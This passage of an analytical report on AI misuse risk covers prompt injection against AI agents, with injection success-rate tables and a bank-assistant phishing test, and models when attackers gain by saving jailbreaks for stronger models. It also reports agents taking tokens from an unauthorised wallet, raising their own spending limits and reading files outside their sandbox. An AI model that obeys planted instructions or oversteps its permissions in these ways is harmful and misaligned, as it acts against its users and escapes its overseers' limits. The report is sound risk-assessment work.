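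An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found a steeper relationship. In it, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The two results don't conflict, because the earlier question was about what models can do and the later one was about what novices achieve with them.

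Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that experts also expected two measures together to bring the risk back close to its original level, even if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The measures were keeping the weights of leading models private while protecting the models against jailbreaks, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. The screening would work whether or not an attacker had found a jailbreak, but the estimate assumes that all the major economies require it.

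### When harm grows more slowly than uplift, and when it grows faster

An attack has many steps, and AI may help with only some of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* splits a biological attack into six parameters, including the number of people with the intent and resources, their chances of technical and operational success, the likelihood of an epidemic, and the number of deaths. If AI doubles the chance of technical success and changes nothing else, the risk from that group of attackers doubles. If it also attracts less patient people, who more often fail at the later steps, the risk per attacker falls, and the total risk rises by a smaller proportion than the number of attackers.

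Attackers can also be limited by how much time people have to read their posts, which more AI does not increase. Anthropic investigated nine influence operations that used Claude to produce fake news sites, fake people and political posts. Most of the content drew little or no genuine attention. Anthropic had stopped some of the operations before they could build an audience, but those with the widest reach already had state radio or television to distribute their material.

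With common crimes, potential victims also learn to defend themselves, which limits the damage. A method that hits a thousand companies attracts attention, and the next company may be ready for it. Losses can then level off even while the attackers' models improve.

That limit doesn't apply to rare catastrophes, which can make expected harm grow faster than uplift. Suppose 1,000 attacks a year cause $10,000 of damage each, and each also has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The ordinary damage comes to $10 million a year and the expected damage from disasters to $100 million. Now suppose a better model doubles the ordinary damage and triples the chance of disaster. The expected total rises nearly threefold, from $110 million to $320 million, and $200 million of the increase comes from the higher chance of disaster.

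The chance of disaster can rise faster than ordinary damage when an attack succeeds only if every step goes right. In the earlier calculation with 18 possible fatal mistakes, reducing the average number of mistakes by about a third made a flawless plan more than twenty times as likely. In the biology forecasts, a small increase in probability also adds many expected deaths. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise in the annual chance of one from 0.3% to 0.7% would mean 400 more expected deaths a year.

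Records of past attacks are nearly useless for detecting this kind of growth. In the invented example, the yearly chance of at least one disaster rises from about 1% to about 3%. At the higher rate, investigators in about 97 years out of 100 would see only the ordinary damage and report that it had doubled.

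## When the exploited model holds someone else's permissions

A person can also exploit a model that works for somebody else. Many people let AI agents read their mail, browse the web or edit their code, and an attacker can hide instructions in what these agents read, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the agent obeys, it acts against its own user. The person with ten hours could try this without an account at any AI company, and wouldn't have to understand anything the agent produces.

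### How an agent gets hijacked

An agent receives both its user's request and the contents of an email as text, and has to work out whose instructions to follow. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes an email with hidden instructions to send the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent mistakes the hidden instructions for legitimate ones and forwards the messages, which it can do because the user gave it access to them.

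Refusal training offers little protection here, because the attacker's instruction can be an ordinary one, such as forwarding a message, which people ask agents to do every day. Unlike a jailbreaker, the attacker has to make the instruction look as if it came from the user.

The working formula still applies, with some changes. The number of attempts depends on how many agents read the planted text. Anthropic points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that obeys it, so attempts can multiply as more people use agents, even if the attacker does no extra work. The chance of bypass becomes the chance that an agent obeys the text. The gain depends on what the agent has permission to access, such as mail, money or code.

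Free models matter less here than they do for jailbreaks, because an open-weight model may be as capable as the hijacked one but has no access to the victim's mailbox. The baseline is instead what the attacker could get without hijacking a model, through ordinary fraud such as phishing.

### Permissions as the ceiling on damage

A stronger model can increase the damage because it completes more of the tasks that attackers covertly give it and because people trust it with more access.

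In an invented example, an attacker emails a hidden instruction to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, and 2% of the agents obey, so the attacker hijacks 20. Carrying out the instruction takes four steps. If the agents run on an older model that gets each step right 80% of the time, about 8 of the 20 finish the task (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41). If they run on a newer model that gets each step right 95% of the time, about 16 finish (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). The harm from each finished task depends on the agent's permissions.

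| What the agent can do | Harm per finished task | Older agent, 8 tasks finished | Newer agent, 16 tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | $50 | $400 | $800 |
| Read and send mail | $500 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Read and send mail, and pay | $2,500 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

With the same permissions, the newer agent does twice the damage. If people also let the newer agent make payments, while the older one could only read, the damage rises a hundredfold, from $400 to $40,000. The share of agents that obey the attacker would have to fall from 2% to 0.02% to offset that increase.

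Even an agent that can only read can do some harm, because it can pass a false message to its user. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe testing this at a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account and planted an instruction in the transfer description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a personalised phishing message. This made the phishing more believable than an email from a stranger, because the message appeared inside the bank's own app.

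Evidence that stronger agents receive more access is mostly indirect. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the leaked instructions that Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.2. The instructions cover 128 tools, and the agent can phone a restaurant to book a table, fetch verification codes from Gmail and renew a prescription from a photograph of the bottle. Those leaked five months earlier for Fable 5 were about an eighth as long. The difference suggests the product now does much more, though length is a crude measure.

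### How often hijacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded. Every model obeyed some of the planted instructions, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, an attack that works on one model may fail on another. The researchers published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model, and none worked on any of the closed models.

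Gray Swan AI, which ran the competition, has since built a test from attacks that worked on several models. The latest version contains 1,804 attacks. Running them on newer models reasonably approximates a fixed-skill attacker who copies what others have found. According to Anthropic, such an attacker, given 15 attempts, would succeed 6.5% of the time against Fable 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. The success rate was 9.2% against the most robust model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

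These rates depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder reported rates of 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the test. Both rates more than doubled on the latest version, which has more attacks and a slightly different set-up.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares how well four models resist attackers that refine their methods. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

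| Model | Coding | Operating a computer's screen | Web browser | Web browser, newest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 12.0% | 50.7% | 1.16% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.43% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |

Gray Swan AI trained the coding attacker partly on Sonnet 4.6, which inflates that model's figure. The Mythos models were generally harder to hijack than the others, but Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor in all three settings, and about five times worse in the browser. The newest safeguards removed almost all of the difference between the models. As with jailbreaks, a model's capability seems to matter less than the work its developer puts into protecting it.

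Attackers who can try repeatedly do much better. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer's screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the model must have resisted every attempt in some situations. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

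The September card for Fable 5.1 shows that success depends heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan AI trained an automated attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against newer ones in 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic considers this test far too favorable to the attacker, because it trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. An amateur has neither advantage, so the lower figure is probably closer to what an amateur could achieve, unless somebody releases the stronger attacker as a tool.

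The same test showed that a safeguard against jailbreaks can make an agent easier to hijack. A classifier passes requests that look like hacking from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, and instructions planted in code often look like hacking. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and every success came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. This comparison may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, because the classifier could have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

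Tests by other organisations also found improvement in most model families. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures how often planted instructions succeed while agents do realistic office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The successful attacks include data theft and ransomware. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, and it designed its attacks to work on leading models, so the comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates.

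| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% |
| Grok | Grok 4.5, 91.4% | Grok 4.7, 33.3% |
| Muse | Muse Spark 1.1, 38.6% | Muse Wonder, 15.2% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.7-Max, 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max, 30.5% |
| GLM | GLM-5.2, 39.0% | GLM-5.3, 37.1% |
| Claude | Opus 5, 10.0% | Fable 5.2, 10.0% |
| Kimi | Kimi K3, 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 50.0% |

The margins of error are about four to seven percentage points, so the small changes for Qwen and GLM could be due to chance. The falls for GPT, Grok and Muse and the rise for Kimi are real.

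In the worked example, a fall to less than a quarter, like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, would more than offset the newer agent's better completion rate, but it would not offset a large increase in access. If people also let the newer agent make payments when the older one could only send mail, the damage would still more than double, from $4,000 to about $9,100.

Unlike jailbreakers, attackers who use prompt injection can't choose which model they exploit, because they depend on what the victim runs. But an attacker who plants the same text in front of thousands of agents doesn't need to choose, because the text will work on the agents that are most easily fooled.

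### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have started to try this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks, which a fixed-skill attacker could use.

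Other cases are demonstrations by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that hijacked agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, which works in a user's browser, and another planted false information in an agent's memory.

The websites show that people have attempted these attacks, and the demonstrations reveal weaknesses, but neither shows how much money victims have lost. Losses may also be hard to recognise, because someone who finds a strange payment in their account may never learn that a web page caused it, and the page may have changed by the time anyone looks.

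### Whether limits can hold the damage constant

Limited permissions could in principle cap the harm from a hijacked agent, however capable its model is. An agent with no access to a bank account can't pay anyone, and one with a $100 monthly allowance can't lose more than $100 of its user's money a month. If everyone kept to such limits, a better model could finish more hijacked tasks, but the maximum harm from each would stay the same.

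The limit has to cover everything the agent can reach, not just what its user told it to use. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model had to test a cryptocurrency app, couldn't get free tokens for the fees, and took some from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and were worth little. Nobody had hijacked the model, but an attacker's instruction could lead an agent to the same wallet.

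A capable agent may also be able to raise its own spending limit. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests* that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found agents could do this when they had access to the emails used for approval. A confirmation step therefore protects the user only if it runs through a channel the agent can't use, such as a separate device. This requirement constrains an agent whose ordinary work includes fetching verification codes from email.

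Anthropic reports a related problem with sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which agents often work. An outside tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, then found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. These cases were rare and involved no attacker, but they suggest that limits need stronger technical enforcement as models improve, because a newer agent may easily find a gap that an older one would never have found.

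Strict limits also make an agent less useful. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Separating the two abilities would block many hijacks, but it would also prevent an assistant from reading an email and replying to it. Under the instructions that 凤凰网 describes, Fable 5.2 must refuse to transfer money, trade shares or enter real passwords, even if the user authorises it, so people who want an agent to pay their bills have to make the payments themselves. Such an instruction also works only while the model obeys it, whereas withholding access to the account works even if the model is hijacked.

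Automatic checks are less work for the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now defaults to a mode in which one check inspects incoming material for planted instructions and another blocks actions that look dangerous. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, this mode cut the success rate of attacks against Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero. However, the attacks came from earlier tests on Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do after studying the new checks. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

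Limits on each agent don't cap the total damage. If each agent has a $100 allowance and the hijack rate stays constant, ten times as many agents means ten times the possible loss. The limits are useful mainly because they rule out the worst cases, such as an emptied account.

The burden of a confirmation step depends on how often the agent has to ask. If checking a payment takes 30 seconds, a household with five payments a month spends less than three minutes on it, while a company with 2,000 invoices spends about 17 hours. Whoever approves the invoices will probably stop reading them closely long before the end. Such a company has good reason to let its agent make small payments without asking, and to raise the limit each time it gets a better model.

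## Whether an attacker gains by saving a bypass for a stronger model

The attackers in the previous sections used a bypass as soon as they had one, but they could also keep it secret and use it on a more capable AI model later. In a simple calculation, an attacker gains by waiting if the bypass's half-life is longer than about three months. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, and nobody has measured how long secret bypasses last.

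### The best time to use a bypass

dlscience's calculation uses the strictest sense of "fixed", in which the attacker has one technique and never changes it. The attacker chooses how many months, Δ, to wait before using it.

During the wait, the bypass may stop working because the company improves its safeguards, someone else reports the same technique, or it fails on a new model. If its half-life is *h* months, the chance that it still works is 2^(−Δ/*h*). Meanwhile, the models' capability doubles every *τ* months. dlscience assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value, so a bypass is worth twice as much after one doubling and three times as much after two. Compared with using the bypass now, the expected value of waiting is

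*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

To find the best wait, set the derivative to zero, which gives

1/(*τ* + Δ) = ln 2/*h*

The left side is the percentage by which one more month raises the value of a working bypass. It shrinks over time, because each doubling adds the same amount to a larger total. The right side is the monthly risk of losing the bypass, which stays constant. The attacker should wait until the two are equal:

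Δ\* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*

The best wait is the average lifetime of a bypass minus one doubling time. The average lifetime is *h*/ln 2, where *h* is the half-life. If the best wait is negative, the attacker should use the bypass at once.

dlscience sets *τ* to 4.3 months, METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI models can complete.

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
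|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 8.1 | 3.4 |

If a bypass has a half-life of 12 months, waiting nearly doubles its expected value, but the attacker ends up with nothing slightly more than half the time. An attacker who needs the money may prefer a smaller but certain gain.

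Slower progress also makes waiting less attractive. If capability doubles every eight months, as the UK AI Security Institute found for cybersecurity tasks, the best wait for the same bypass falls to about nine months and the expected value of saving it falls to 1.3. Waiting is then better than using the bypass immediately only if the half-life is longer than about five and a half months.

### Changing the assumptions

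dlscience acknowledges that value may not grow by the same amount with each doubling. If it doubles whenever capability does, the expected value becomes

*U*(Δ) = 2^(Δ/*τ* − Δ/*h*)

In this version, the attacker should wait indefinitely if *h* is longer than *τ*, because every further month of waiting raises the expected value, and should act at once if *h* is shorter. No attacker waits forever, so this version must leave something out.

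One missing factor is impatience. If the attacker values a gain half as much when it comes *d* months later, this has the same effect on the calculation as a second half-life. Rivals matter too. The half-life already includes the risk that others find and report the bypass, but it gets shorter if more people start looking. If these new rivals alone would halve its chance of survival every *r* months, the combined half-life is

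1/*h*′ = 1/*h* + 1/*d* + 1/*r*

Suppose all three half-lives are 12 months. With no impatience or new rivals, the best wait in dlscience's version is 13 months. Impatience cuts it to 4.4 months, and new rivals cut it further to 1.5 months, when the expected gain from waiting is only 4%. In the version where value doubles, adding new rivals changes the impatient attacker's best choice from waiting indefinitely to acting at once, because the combined half-life falls from six months to four, just below the doubling time.

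The result changes even more if free models improve too. The attacker can use free models whether or not they save the bypass, so the timing should depend only on what the bypass adds. Suppose free models stay *L* months behind the best one. In dlscience's version, after a wait of Δ months, the best model is worth 1 + Δ/*τ* and a free one 1 + (Δ − *L*)/*τ*. The difference is *L*/*τ* however long the attacker waits, so waiting risks losing the bypass and gains nothing. If value instead doubles each time capability doubles, what the bypass adds doubles as well, and the free models don't affect the timing. So if free models stay *L* months behind, waiting helps the attacker only if each doubling of capability adds more value than the one before.

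*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion about software attacks. When the stakes stay constant, as they do for criminals who exploit stolen credit card details, the best policy is to start attacking as soon as possible and continue for as long as possible. Waiting is better for a government that expects a rare crisis in which an attack would be worth far more than usual.

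Their model also separates two probabilities. "Persistence" is the chance that a means of attack still works next year if the attacker doesn't use it, and "stealth" is the chance that it still works if they do. In one example, the value of an attack each year depends on a die roll, persistence is 80%, and the attacker discounts future gains by 10% a year. If stealth is 10%, the attacker should wait for a roll of at least three. If stealth is also 80%, they should attack every year, because using the means of attack doesn't shorten its life.

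dlscience's formula has no counterpart to stealth, because the attacker uses the bypass at a single chosen time. If an attacker can use a bypass quietly today and again on next year's model, they have no reason to save it. Monitoring makes quiet use harder, so it may encourage some attackers to hold their bypasses back. That delays harm, and gives the company time to close the gap by accident.

The value of saving a bypass also depends on how hard it is to replace. Davies's team needed about seven hours to break a well-defended system with a new jailbreak. People who can do that lose about a day's work when a company repairs the flaw they used, so they have little reason to save a bypass. The person with ten hours couldn't easily replace one, but would probably be relying on a public bypass, which other people may expose at any time. Saving makes most sense for someone who has a secret bypass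 and would struggle to find another.

### How long jailbreaks last

Most of the evidence concerns public jailbreaks, which companies can study and block. *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested prompts people had shared online on three versions of GPT-3.5. Prompts from the major online communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions. On the November version, about 71% of them succeeded less than a tenth of the time. If all of them worked in June, their half-life would be just under three months, although a single update may have caused the whole loss.

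The November version also refused harmless questions placed inside the failed prompts, such as what 1 + 1 is. This suggests it was reacting to the prompts rather than the questions, so a secret prompt might have kept working longer. How long attacks kept working also varied between models. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its attacks every two weeks and found that all but one became less effective on GPT-3.5, while results on GPT-4 were more stable.

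In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that fewer known jailbreaks worked on each successive Claude model, with 130 working on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The jailbreaks came from the catalogue of 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for such findings.

An attacker gains by saving a bypass for the next model if the chance that the bypass survives, multiplied by the factor by which its value grows, is greater than one. Assuming that every jailbreak that worked on a newer model had also worked on the previous one, someone holding a typical jailbreak from this catalogue would have gained by waiting for Opus 4.8 if the new model was worth at least 1.4 times as much to them as the old one. They would have gained by waiting for Fable 5 only if it was worth about eight times as much as Opus 4.8. The figure for Fable 5 is probably too high, because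 the model was suspended before testing finished, so the 11 jailbreaks found to work on it are a minimum.

*JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and also found that newer models in the same family were generally harder to jailbreak. But smaller models were sometimes harder to jailbreak than larger ones because they couldn't follow a complicated attack. Such an attack might work only once models are capable enough to follow it.

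A bypass can also start working again. Franco's attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on the older Fable 5, although the change of attacker may explain part of the increase. dlscience's formula assumes that a bypass never works again once it has stopped working, but an attacker with nothing to lose could retry it on each release.

A company can't repair a secret bypass it doesn't know about, but the bypass may not work on a newly trained model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, come closest to measuring this risk alone. They gave the same safety training to small models that had been through separate rounds of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each of 150 models, 20 times per prompt.

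When two models shared the same pretraining and differed only in the order of the examples in later training, 75% of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model also did so on the other. This fell to 61% when the models were pretrained separately on the same data, and to 59% when they were pretrained on different data. After new pretraining, the attack template that worked best on one model was still the best in only 27% of cases, but a saved bypass can be useful without being the best.

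Saving a bypass for a much more capable model is risky, because such models are often newly pretrained, and these results show that an old bypass is less likely to work on them. At a survival rate of 61%, the attacker would gain by waiting only if the new model were worth more than 1.6 times as much as the old one. However, the models tested had at most one billion parameters and no separate classifiers, and companies usually strengthen their safety training between releases, so the rate for a leading commercial model could be quite different.

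Jailbreaks sometimes last a long time after being reported because nobody acts on the report. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper writes that he sent SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Anthropic, however, blocked the technique in Amazon's report within three weeks of Fable 5's release. A single half-life for all companies would hide this difference. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for public statistics on how long repairs take.

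### The comparison with stored software exploits

Governments and criminals have long faced the same choice with zero-day exploits, which use software flaws unknown to the software's maker. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) studied 207 exploits that a private research group had collected over 14 years. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter became publicly known within about a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret.

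Jailbreaks probably don't last as long as software flaws. If they did, dlscience's formula would recommend waiting about six and a half years to use one. A software flaw stays the same until someone changes the code, whereas AI companies regularly replace their models and retrain their classifiers. A company can also repair a hosted model for every user at once, while a study cited by Axelrod and Iliev found that about 30% of disclosed software flaws were still unpatched after a month. However, Anthropic writes that software flaws are generally easier to find and repair than jailbreaks, which would help a secret jailbreak survive.

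Maintaining a stockpile is also expensive. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost one programme $125 million to $375 million over five years, partly because nobody knows how long the underlying flaws will last. Jailbreaks may be much cheaper to replace, but an attacker can't check that a saved one still works without exposing it to the AI company's monitoring systems.

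AI may now be shortening the life of stored exploits. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reports of flaws found by AI numbered in the single or double digits through most of 2025, and Anthropic then reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious ones. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raises the possibility that owners will use their exploits before someone fixes the flaws. But owners may still prefer to wait for an important target, and AI may not find the flaws their exploits rely on. Aspen Digital adds that faster discovery has not yet led to faster repairs.

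Axelrod and Iliev argue that a growing market for exploits leads more people to search for them, which shortens each one's life and encourages earlier use. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, since rewards for reporting them and companies' own automated searches should also make saving one less attractive.

### Reading today's misuse figures

If attackers are saving their best bypasses, current misuse figures understate the harm they could do. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, for example, covers only people who acted and got caught. Creo and colleagues interpret the stable complexity of jailbreak attempts as a sign of limited human ingenuity, but the pattern would look the same if the most skilled attackers were holding back.

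Hoarding would also make attacks fewer but more damaging. Suppose every attacker has a bypass with a half-life of 12 months and waits 13 months, the best delay according to dlscience's formula. Only 47% of the bypasses would still work, but each of those would be worth four times as much. If damage is proportional to a bypass's worth, there would be about half as many attacks as without hoarding but nearly twice as much damage, so a company that counted only incidents would think the problem had shrunk.

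No one seems to have documented a case of attackers stockpiling jailbreaks. dlscience considers it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups stockpile them, but gives no example and relies on the comparison with software exploits. Low misuse figures can't establish whether attackers are saving jailbreaks, because misuse would also be low if few attackers had good ones or if safeguards were working.

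Attacks that follow the release of a much stronger model would be more informative. If attackers had been saving bypasses for it, some should soon use effective techniques that nobody has reported before. None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's threat report used Fable or Mythos, but this is only weak evidence against a large stockpile of bypasses saved for those models, since anyone with a durable bypass might still be waiting for their successors.
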